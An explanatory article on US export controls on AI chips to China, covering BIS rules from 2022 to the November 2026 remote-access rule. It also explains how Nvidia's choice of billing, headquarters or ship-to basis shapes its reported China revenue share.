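# Export controls and China's share of AI chip revenue: what sales-by-destination data show

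## The chips, the firms and the export rules

Export controls are government rules that forbid firms to send certain goods and technology to certain countries or users without a licence. The United States has applied them to the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips since October 2022, mainly to keep those chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules and has revised them several times, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them. Most of the chips at issue come from the US company Nvidia, and its US rival AMD sells a smaller number of comparable ones.

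Investors, officials and journalists often judge the controls by the China share, the part of a chipmaker's revenue that its accounts assign to China, usually together with Hong Kong. The figure is published every quarter and is free to look up, but it is easy to misread because a chip passes through companies in several countries before anyone trains a model on it, and accountants could reasonably differ on which country to assign the sale to. BIS has tied its rules at different times to the chip's computing power, the country of delivery, the location of the buyer's head office and, since November 2026, the identity of whoever rents the machine remotely.

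### From a design in California to a tenant in Beijing

The chips that BIS controls are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that carry out many multiplications at once. SIA (2025), the trade association of the American chip industry, describes an "AI accelerator" as processing logic that often comes with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and networking. HBM is a stack of memory chips placed close to the processor so that data can move quickly between the two.

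Nvidia designed the H100, the chip that opened its Hopper generation in 2022, but it owns no chip factory. It orders the processors from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs use TSMC processes tailored to them. The memory comes from a handful of makers, chiefly the Korean firm SK Hynix. TSMC or a specialist packaging company then mounts the processor and memory on a common base and tests the result. Nvidia pays the foundry, the memory maker and the packager, and it owns the finished chip.

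Nvidia seldom sells a chip directly to the company that will use it. Its direct customers are mostly distributors, which resell hardware, and server builders, such as Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan or Dell and Supermicro in the United States. A server builder puts eight H100s into one machine with ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling, then sells the machine to a cloud company, a smaller data-centre operator or a distributor. The company that runs the chips is the end customer. A large cloud company may well have agreed its order with Nvidia beforehand, but Nvidia still invoices the server builder.

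A data centre operator can also rent out time on its chips over a network, without moving any hardware. The trade calls this infrastructure as a service, and regulators call it remote access. Suppose a Chinese internet company rents a thousand H100s in Malaysia. TSMC sells the processors to Nvidia, which sells the chips to a Taiwanese server builder. The builder sells 125 servers to a Malaysian operator, perhaps through a distributor in Singapore, and the operator sells computing hours to the Chinese company. A Chinese company pays for the computing and the machines are in Malaysia, but the only sale in Nvidia's books is the one to the server builder in Taiwan.

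American law applies to this chain even when no American company is party to the sale. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and every leading-edge foundry depends on such technology. BIS therefore regulates exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A Taiwanese server builder selling to a buyer in Shenzhen needs the same permission as a seller in California.

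### How BIS measures a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a quantity that it calls total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary on the latest rule, gives the definition in words: twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the operation. As a formula:

TPP = 2 × M × L

Here M is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and L is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The formula includes a factor of two because each multiply-accumulate operation consists of one multiplication and one addition. Nvidia's data sheets already count these separately, so a reader can multiply the advertised rate by the bit length without doubling.

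An H100 performs at most 494.75 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates per second, or 989.5 trillion single operations, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, which gives the same TPP (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for matrices in which half of the entries are zero, but BIS excludes that rate.

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so its TPP is identical. The H20, which Nvidia cut down to fit the rules for China, reaches 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368.

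| Chip | Peak rate at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 758 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 5,068 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 758 |

The last column uses the threshold from the rule of November 2026. TechCrunch put it at about 750 H100s or H200s, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats that figure. This is about right, since dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 per chip gives 757.96, so it takes 758 chips to reach it, and 750 would fall about 1% short. National Law Review also gives 758, or 95 eight-GPU servers. With Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, it takes 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

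TPP does not measure memory. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing power, but its memory is faster. Computing power matters most for training a large model, but memory speed often limits how fast a finished model runs, because the chip must read the model's parameters from memory again for each piece of text it produces. For a while, regulators looked only at TPP and rated the H20 as a weak chip.

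### The first rules and Nvidia's answers to them

BIS (2024) dates the start of its controls on advanced computing to the rule it issued on 7 October 2022. In late August of that year, the government had told Nvidia by letter that it needed licences to send China the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. The October rule made this a general requirement. Exporters needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to send China any chip with both a processing performance of at least 4,800, computed much as TPP is today, and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 met both thresholds, with a performance of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The same rule restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories, including chipmaking machines.

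The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so within months Nvidia slowed the links of the A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes per second, renamed them the A800 and H800, and sold them in China without a licence. The H800 had the same 15,832 TPP as the H100.

BIS closed this gap with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), announced on 17 October 2023 and in effect from 17 November. The rule replaced the test of link speed with one that combined TPP and "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Any data-centre chip of 4,800 TPP or more now needed a licence. A weaker chip also needed one unless it had a TPP below 2,400 and a density below 3.2, a TPP below 1,600, or a very low density. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of 814 square millimetres, giving a density of about 2.9.

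The 2023 rule also changed whom the controls covered. Before it, a Chinese company could have had H100s delivered to a subsidiary abroad. From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the goods were going. The regulations call these countries, some two dozen including Russia and Iran, Country Group D:5, a label that recurs in every later rule. Exporters also needed a licence for every buyer in about 40 countries, by the count in Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

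Officials wrote in 2023 that the purpose of the controls was to limit China's ability to obtain technologies it could use to modernise its armed forces in ways that threaten the United States and its allies. In a notice correcting the 2023 rules, BIS added that this aim covers both buying and manufacturing advanced chips. By November 2026 the dangers officials cited included the possibility that hostile actors could use strong AI models for purposes ranging from weapons design to cyber-espionage.

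The main objection to the controls comes from the industry. In 2025, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months, arguing that shutting American chipmakers out of China benefits their Chinese competitors (Financial Express, 2026). Whether it does depends on how many domestic chips Chinese firms would have bought without the controls, given that their government was already urging them to buy domestic.

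### Memory, foundries and a scheme for the whole world

Three more rules came in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The first, issued on 2 December 2024, extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and further kinds of chipmaking equipment, and widened the range of foreign-made goods that BIS claims to control (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). Until then, a Chinese chip designer who could not buy an H100 could still buy the memory needed to build a rival to it.

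In mid-January 2025 BIS addressed the risk that a designer in China might send a design to a factory in Taiwan without stating what the chip was for. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. They can do this if, for instance, BIS has approved the designer or a trusted packager confirms the chip's size.

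The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, went much further. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, one exception covered 18 allies and partners. Another allowed exports of limited amounts of computing power to anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. According to National Law Review, the limit was 26,900,000 TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Trusted operators could apply for a standing permission to build data centres abroad. The rule also included the first control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

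The rule took formal effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally did not have to comply until 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, so the rule never bound anyone in practice. Its text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied.

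### The H20, the 15% and the H200

The new administration made its first move against China by letter, without publishing a rule. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect speed. BIS can impose a requirement on a single company this way, and had done so in August 2022. The criterion was new because officials had noticed that chips with low TPP but fast memory are good for running models, and they stopped relying on TPP alone. A few days later they told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely.

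The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales in China in return. The arrangement does not seem to have taken legal form. In its report for the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the 15% but that the government had published no regulation to require it. No such regulation has appeared on the public record since. It would have been open to legal challenge, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids BIS to charge fees for licence applications.

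In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's computing power, to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence for each sale, but BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919 TPP by National Law Review's reckoning, falls just within these limits, while Blackwell chips exceed the TPP limit at 36,000 and up.

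The applicant has to certify a good deal:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exports will delay no American order and take no foundry capacity from American buyers.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped for use in the United States, so that two chips must go to American users for each one that goes to China.
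- The Chinese recipient will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test the chips there, though it may test a sample from each batch.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for reexports from abroad and for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese firm might therefore get a licence for H200s in Beijing but would have almost no chance of one for its data centre in Malaysia. Because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, Nvidia must first bring them into the United States for testing, where, according to Financial Express, they incur a 25% tariff. The government thus collects a share of the trade as an import duty, which the ban on export taxes does not cover. BIS's list of licence conditions does not include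 a payment.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, defended the change by saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", an argument close to Huang's own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the change shrank the gap between the best Nvidia chip and the best one China could buy from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Dividing roughly 56,000 TPP, the class of the B300, by the H20's 2,368 and then by the H200's 15,832 gives those ratios.

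Chips licensed for export to China are not always delivered. Beijing restricted imports of the H200, and Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rules so far covered only the movement of hardware, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 still seemed free to rent one. BIS had advised that a firm providing computing capacity ships nothing to its user and so falls outside the regulations. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, well out of proportion to their economies, and National Law Review attributes much of this to data centres that served Chinese tenants.

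BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule released in mid-November and in force since its publication on 19 November. An interim final rule binds at once while the agency still collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The text refers to "super intelligence" or "SI" chips throughout because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official documents. On the rule's release, BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual remark for an agency to make about its own regulation. The law firm WilmerHale interprets this remark as a sign of disagreement inside the government (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

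The rule's main provision requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre gives or will give more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. As in the 2023 rule, a company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. It takes 95 eight-GPU H100 servers to reach the threshold. Each draws up to about ten kilowatts, so together they need around one megawatt, a small share of a modern data centre's power. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

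Several provisions make the limit hard to avoid. Operators cannot split a Chinese customer across sites, because BIS adds up "linked data centers" that share work over a network. The control also covers a tenant from a permitted country who trains models for a Chinese company, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out. Suppliers must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, and if the operator refuses to provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. If an operator takes on Chinese tenants after the chips have arrived, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence for it.

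According to National Law Review, the new control does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in American data centres, because those chips have never left the country. BIS also exempted computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social networks use to rank products and posts, provided that the supplier files a report.

Data centres that already served Chinese tenants above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found the preamble inconsistent with the exemption for recommender systems, because BIS wrote in the preamble that operators of these systems may continue for 90 days and must then have a licence.

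The sharper dispute is about earlier deployments. BIS says that its 2023 rule, which restricted exports "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, had always covered chips bought on such a company's behalf and chips whose computing power the company mostly used remotely. It says that firms that thought otherwise should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule. Its best evidence is that BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, which would hardly have been necessary if BIS already had the power. Congress has not passed the bill, and a court may have to settle the dispute.

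Under the rule, exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning delivery to a user or country that has no licence. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports monthly what it shipped and to whom. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its Malaysian sites without a licence, as long as it does not rent too much of them to Chinese tenants. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved parties, but BIS's summary names only the five. The Commerce Department had loosened its controls on the Emirates in July (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*).

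Foundries now have fewer ways to treat a chip as harmless. The tighter terms apply when the designer or its parent company is in a controlled country. According to Holland & Knight, they also disrupt designers in Israel, which can no longer count as "authorized" and must get individual approval.

Finally, BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including its country tiers, its control on model weights and most of its exceptions. BIS kept only an exception for companies that develop and make chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which it needs to regulate sales between two foreign companies. The latest accounts, from Holland & Knight on 1 December and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) on 3 December, mention no amendment since the rule took effect.

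## Three ways to assign a chip sale to a country

Chipmakers' accounts follow accounting standards meant for investors in every industry, not BIS's rules. These standards let each company choose what counts as a sale to China.

American companies follow the standard ASC 280, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board maintains. Companies in Europe and much of the rest of the world follow IFRS 8, which the International Accounting Standards Board issued in 2006 and modelled closely on the American text. The two standards have almost the same requirements for reporting revenue by country. A listed company must report the revenue it attributes to its home country and the total it attributes to foreign countries. If revenue from a single foreign country is material, meaning large enough to matter to an investor, the company must list that country separately. It must also disclose how it attributes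 revenue to countries.

Neither standard prescribes that basis, and neither sets a percentage at which a country becomes material. Both come with a model note in which an imaginary company attributes revenue by the location of the customer. That works well until a customer receives its invoices in one country, has its head office in another and takes delivery in a third. Chip firms therefore use three bases:

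- On the billing basis, a firm assigns a sale to the country to which it sends the invoice.
- On the headquarters basis, it assigns the sale to the country where its direct customer has its head office.
- On the ship-to basis, it assigns the sale to the country to which it delivers the goods.

All three methods assign a country to the chip firm's sale to its direct customer. Any later revenue from those chips belongs to other companies.

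The standards also require a company to disclose its revenue from each customer that accounts for 10% or more of the total, though it need not name the customer. Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) reports that three direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. These customers may resell the chips, so it is hard to tell from the figures who runs them.

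### One order in two sets of accounts

Suppose a Chinese internet company wants $100 million of AI servers for a data centre in Malaysia. Its Singapore office orders them from a Taiwanese server builder, which assembles the machines in Taiwan and ships them to Malaysia. The builder records $100 million in revenue from the Singapore office, and Nvidia records what the builder paid it for the chips, say $70 million.

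| Basis | The builder's accounts ($100 million) | Nvidia's accounts ($70 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Singapore | Taiwan |
| Headquarters | China, or Singapore if the builder treats the local office as the customer | Taiwan |
| Ship-to | Malaysia | Taiwan |

China can appear in at most one of the six cells. If the Singapore office is a separate company with its own directors, the builder can reasonably treat it as a Singaporean customer, because the standards do not require anyone to trace a customer to its ultimate parent. BIS does trace customers to their ultimate parents, so the order would need a licence if the chips exceeded BIS's thresholds. Nvidia would still report $70 million of revenue from Taiwan.

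Small changes to this example change the country assigned to the sale. If the builder assembles in Mexico, Nvidia's ship-to country becomes Mexico. If the Chinese company rents the servers from a Malaysian operator, China no longer appears in the table. The builder's $100 million also includes the $70 million it paid Nvidia, so adding up the China revenue of several firms in the chain will count some chips twice.

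The headquarters basis can also overstate China's share. Lenovo, for example, is a Chinese computer maker that makes most of its sales outside China. If it buys graphics chips for laptops and sells the laptops in Germany, a chipmaker using this basis may count the chip sale as Chinese.

### Invoices in Singapore, goods elsewhere

Nvidia used the billing basis until the autumn of 2025. In fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, it billed $23,684 million to Singapore, up from $6,831 million in fiscal 2024 and $2,288 million in fiscal 2023. Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, had become Nvidia's second-largest market after the United States, ahead of Taiwan ($20,573 million) and China ($17,108 million).

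Nvidia explained in a footnote that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing and that the products almost always go elsewhere. Singapore made up 18% of Nvidia's total revenue of $130,497 million by billing location, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% (under $2,610 million). Of the $23,684 million that Nvidia billed there, it must therefore have shipped at least $21,074 million, or 89%, to other countries.

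The usual reason is that multinationals can place orders for all their sites through one purchasing company, which many have put in Singapore. Nvidia sends the invoice there but ships the chips to a server factory. Still, the footnote did not show where the other 89% went, and the size of the revenue reported for Singapore added to suspicions of smuggling that the accounts alone could not confirm or rule out.

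Nvidia last reported revenue by billing location in its *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, for the quarter to 27 July 2025. Revenue billed to Singapore was $10,156 million, or 22% of the total. Nvidia added that over 99% of the controlled data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore came from orders by US-based customers. "Controlled" here refers to the two export classes that cover the stronger AI chips and the servers containing them.

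Chinese buyers can therefore account for only a small share of the Singapore invoices for those chips. Even if all $10,156 million had been for controlled products, the remaining 1% would be less than $102 million in the quarter. That would buy perhaps 3,000 chips at around $30,000 each, a small part of Nvidia's sales but more than enough to pass the threshold in the 2026 remote-access rule. The assurance does not cover the H20, which falls outside both export classes. It also concerns only the customers who placed the orders, and an American customer may install its servers in Malaysia, rent them to a Chinese tenant or resell them.

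Journalists have sometimes mistaken the billing figures for deliveries. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) described Nvidia's old method as based on "shipping destination". That would mean Nvidia delivered $23.7 billion of goods to Singapore in fiscal 2025, at least nine times the real amount.

### Nvidia's change of basis

In its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to 26 October 2025, the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia announced that it now assigns revenue to countries by customers' headquarters instead of billing location. Nvidia said that the billing location often reflected centralised invoicing, and that headquarters give a better picture of where its revenue comes from. It recast earlier periods on the new basis, so there are now two versions of its fiscal 2025 revenue by country.

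| Fiscal 2025 revenue ($ million) | Billing basis | Headquarters basis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61,257 | 77,482 | +16,225 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17,108 | 25,048 | +7,940 |
| Taiwan | 20,573 | 23,600 | +3,027 |
| Singapore and all other countries | 31,559 | 4,367 | −27,192 |
| Total | 130,497 | 130,497 | 0 |

China's share of the same Nvidia sales is 13.1% on the billing basis and 19.2% on the headquarters basis. The extra $7,940 million comes from companies with Chinese head offices that Nvidia invoiced outside mainland China and Hong Kong. It is a net figure, because the headquarters basis also removes from China's total any sales to foreign companies billed in Hong Kong.

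Nvidia has not broken the $7,940 million gap down by billing country, but it must have billed at least $65 million of it in Singapore, Taiwan or the United States. On the billing basis, all countries outside the four that Nvidia listed came to $7,875 million, which would not cover the gap even if all of it had come from Chinese companies. Singapore is the most likely place, because Nvidia billed $23,684 million there in fiscal 2025, while customers with headquarters there accounted for at most $4,367 million, the whole of what is now "Other".

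The gap does not measure evasion. Throughout fiscal 2025, a Chinese company could lawfully buy the H20 and most of Nvidia's gaming and networking products, and could have the invoice sent anywhere. Sending the invoice to Singapore would not have made it legal to sell that company an H100, because BIS already applied its controls based on where the buyer was headquartered.

Adding a fixed percentage to old China figures does not convert them reliably to the new basis, because the gap varies too much. The recast figure is higher than the original by 20% for fiscal 2024, 46% for fiscal 2025, 75% for the quarter to April 2025 ($9,659 million against $5,522 million) and 44% for the quarter to July 2025. The choice of basis also affects the apparent trend. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, China's share fell by almost four percentage points on the billing basis but by only one on the headquarters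 basis.

Comparing figures that assign sales to countries on different bases produces errors. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia reported $7,880 million in revenue from customers headquartered in China. Its original report for the year-earlier quarter gives $2,769 million, but on a different basis, so comparing the two figures wrongly suggests that revenue nearly tripled. The comparable year-earlier figure, in Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the later quarter, is $3,985 million, so revenue about doubled.

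Nvidia's change of method removed the awkward Singapore line, but it also raised the China figure in all the periods above, at a time when sales to China were politically sensitive. This counts against the idea that Nvidia made the change for appearances.

### The Taiwan footnote

The headquarters basis also obscures where chips end up, because many of Nvidia's direct customers are Taiwanese server builders. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia (2026) assigned $42,345 million to Taiwan, about a fifth of its revenue and more than twice the $19,677 million it assigned to China. Few of the chips counted under Taiwan stay there, so Nvidia estimated that 76% of data-centre revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan was attributable to end customers based in the United States and Europe.

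That leaves 24% for end customers everywhere else. The footnote does not give data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers, which also buy gaming and workstation chips, but the published figures set limits on it. If that revenue is D, then 0.24 × D went to end customers outside the United States and Europe.

Nvidia's data-centre sales to Taiwanese companies cannot exceed its total sales to them, $42,345 million, so at most 24% of that, or about $10.2 billion, could have gone elsewhere. Allowing for rounding in the 76% raises this to about $10.4 billion. Nvidia's revenue from everything other than data centres was $22,201 million worldwide. Even if Taiwanese companies had bought all of it, the other $20,144 million of their purchases would have been data-centre products, and 24% of that gives a minimum of about $4.8 billion. Leaving rounding aside, the true figure lies between $4.8 billion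 and $10.2 billion, probably nearer the top, since Taiwanese companies did not buy all the world's gaming chips.

"Elsewhere" covers Taiwan itself, Japan, South Korea, India, the Gulf states, South-East Asia and China. If Chinese companies had accounted for the full $10.2 billion, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese demand would have been $29.8 billion, and China's share would have been 13.8% instead of the 9.1% in the accounts. The $10.2 billion is the most that sales through Taiwan could add to China's total, and the real addition must be much smaller because the other countries on the list were large buyers.

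The estimate also varies a good deal, with Nvidia putting the American and European share at 86% for the quarter to October 2025 but 76% for the whole year. If data-centre products made up a similar share of Taiwanese purchases all year, the other three quarters must have averaged about 71%. Nvidia does not explain in the footnote how it identifies end customers, and an end customer "based in" the United States may well run its machines in another country.

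The United States line has no footnote on end customers, although some American direct customers are also server builders. Dell and Supermicro sell machines worldwide, and a server that either sells to an operator in Malaysia adds to the American total in Nvidia's accounts. The line was $149.617 billion in fiscal 2026. One unnamed direct customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue that year, or about $47.5 billion. This is more than the whole Taiwan line, so the customer must have its headquarters in the United States. Nvidia does not disclose whether the customer uses the chips or resells them.

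Sales can also move between the American and Taiwanese lines even when the final buyers stay the same. Nvidia's revenue counts as Taiwanese if an American cloud company orders servers from a Taiwanese builder, but as American if the cloud company buys the chips itself and hires the builder only to assemble the servers. Nvidia's description of its direct customers has widened accordingly. In July 2025 the company listed board makers, distributors, server builders and system integrators. By October it had added cloud companies, and by February 2026 developers of AI models.

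This makes the latest figures hard to interpret. Between the first and second quarters of fiscal 2027, revenue from Taiwan rose from $12,006 million to $26,985 million, while revenue from the United States fell from $63,769 million to $60,074 million. The shift could mean that American cloud companies went back to ordering through Taiwanese builders, with the servers going to the same places as before, or that orders from Asian buyers jumped. The footnote would help to distinguish these explanations, but Nvidia left it out of the table for the second quarter. If 24% of Taiwan revenue still came from sales outside the United States and Europe, those sales would be worth as much as $6.5 billion in three months.

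### Choosing a basis for the question

The best basis for estimating how much revenue an export rule puts at risk depends on the rule. The ship-to basis suits the October 2022 controls on deliveries to China. The headquarters basis comes closest for the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies, as long as the Chinese company buys directly from the chipmaker. No basis in use captures the remote-access rule, because access to the chips is rented out after the sale.

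Even on the right basis, a country's revenue figure combines chips that need a licence with products that do not. In the quarter to July 2025, when the H20 ban was in force, Nvidia reported that it sold none of these chips to China-based customers. Revenue from customers with Chinese headquarters was still $3,985 million, or 8.5% of the total, all of it from other products. In the same quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s, which it had designed for the Chinese market, to an unrestricted customer outside China. An investor who wants to know what a rule will cost therefore needs revenue by product as well as by country, which Nvidia gives only occasionally, in the text of its reports.

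The headquarters basis is the best of the three for measuring demand from Chinese firms. The billing basis is a poor substitute because it missed almost a third of the revenue that Nvidia now assigns to China for fiscal 2025. The headquarters figure still leaves out what Chinese companies buy through foreign server builders and what they rent, and it includes what Chinese manufacturers buy and then sell abroad. A table of revenue by the headquarters of end customers would fix most of these problems, and Nvidia must have at least a rough one, or it could not have estimated the 76%.

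Only the ship-to basis is suited to counting the chips located in China, and Nvidia does not publish its revenue that way, apart from the 2% ceiling for Singapore. Even a full ship-to table would miss some of these chips, because Nvidia's deliveries usually end at a server factory. The chips in a server that a builder later sends from Taiwan to Shenzhen would be listed under Taiwan. The sale into China would be the builder's, and the customs record would not show who designed the chips.

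## Nvidia's China revenue as the rules changed

The series on the headquarters basis begins with fiscal 2024, which ended in January 2024. The annual figures below come from *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's fiscal 2026 accounts, and the quarterly figures come from the report Nvidia (2026) filed in August for the quarter to 26 July. The rest are calculated by subtraction. Each April quarter is the half-year minus the July quarter, and the half-year to January 2026 is the full year minus its first half.

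| Period | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong ($ million) | Total revenue ($ million) | China share | AI chips Nvidia could sell in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 12,330 | 60,922 | 20.2% | A800 and H800 until autumn 2023 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 25,048 | 130,497 | 19.2% | H20 |
| Fiscal 2026 | 19,677 | 215,938 | 9.1% | H20, only by licence from 9 April 2025 |
| Quarter to 27 April 2025 | 9,659 | 44,062 | 21.9% | H20 until 9 April |
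| Quarter to 27 July 2025 | 3,985 | 46,743 | 8.5% | None |
| Half-year to 25 January 2026 | 6,033 | 125,133 | 4.8% | H20 by licence |
| Quarter to 26 April 2026 | 4,550 | 81,615 | 5.6% | H20 and H200 by licence |
| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | 7,880 | 96,221 | 8.2% | H20 and H200 by licence |

Nvidia announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. It did not split these figures by country. The only China figure it gave on the day of the announcement was $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper chips.

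China's share of Nvidia's revenue barely changed in the year after BIS banned exports of the A800 and H800 to China, then halved in fiscal 2026. It has risen back above 8% since early 2026, although Nvidia has sold few AI chips in China in that time.

Older figures exist only on the billing basis. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025) gives China's share as 26% for 2021, 21.5% for 2022, 17% for 2023 and 13% for 2024, although each figure is for the fiscal year that ended the following January. From the first of those years to the second, revenue from China fell from $7.1 billion to $5.8 billion while Nvidia's total stayed near $27 billion. The first restrictions came in late August 2022, more than halfway through the second year, so they can explain only part of that drop. Gaming chip sales also slumped worldwide that year.

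Asianet Newsable's last entry, $11.3 billion or 7.6% for the first nine months of 2025, is wrong because it mixes two measures. Nvidia switched from reporting revenue by billing location to reporting it by customer headquarters in the third quarter, so the entry adds $5,522 million and $2,769 million billed to China to about $3.0 billion from customers headquartered there. Using headquarters figures throughout, the nine-month total is about $16.6 billion, or 11%. The sum also implies that Nvidia received roughly $3.0 billion from Chinese companies in each of the last two quarters of fiscal 2026.

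### What a new rule does to the share

Suppose a chipmaker earns $100 billion, $20 billion of it in China, and a new rule costs it $10 billion of Chinese sales. Its China share drops from 20% to 11.1% (10 ÷ 90). If the firm can sell the same chips to someone else, the share drops to 10% and the firm loses no revenue. So the share falls slightly further when the firm replaces the lost sales, even though the rule does it less harm.

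Selling a less powerful chip can maintain revenue while giving customers less computing power. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, the best AI chip that Nvidia could sell in China without a licence changed from the H800 to the H20, which has about 15% of the H800's computing power. Nvidia's revenue from China still rose by 103%, compared with 117% in the rest of the world. China's share of revenue therefore fell only slightly, which on its own would suggest that the October 2023 rule had almost no effect.

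Customers who expect a ban also order early, which raises the share before the rule and lowers it afterwards. Nvidia's revenue from China in the quarter to April 2025 was $9,659 million, 54% above its quarterly average for the previous year, and some of the increase may have been stockpiling. Chinese companies also wanted more chips for running models after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Nvidia's accounts don't show how much each motive contributed.

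Some effects of an export rule don't appear in Nvidia's China revenue. If Nvidia is left with chips it cannot sell, it must write them down, recording the expected loss as a cost immediately. The write-down doesn't change China's share, which is a ratio of revenues. If Nvidia later sells the chips to a buyer in another country, as it did with $650 million of H20s in the quarter to July 2025, the revenue counts there.

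### How much of the fall came from growth elsewhere

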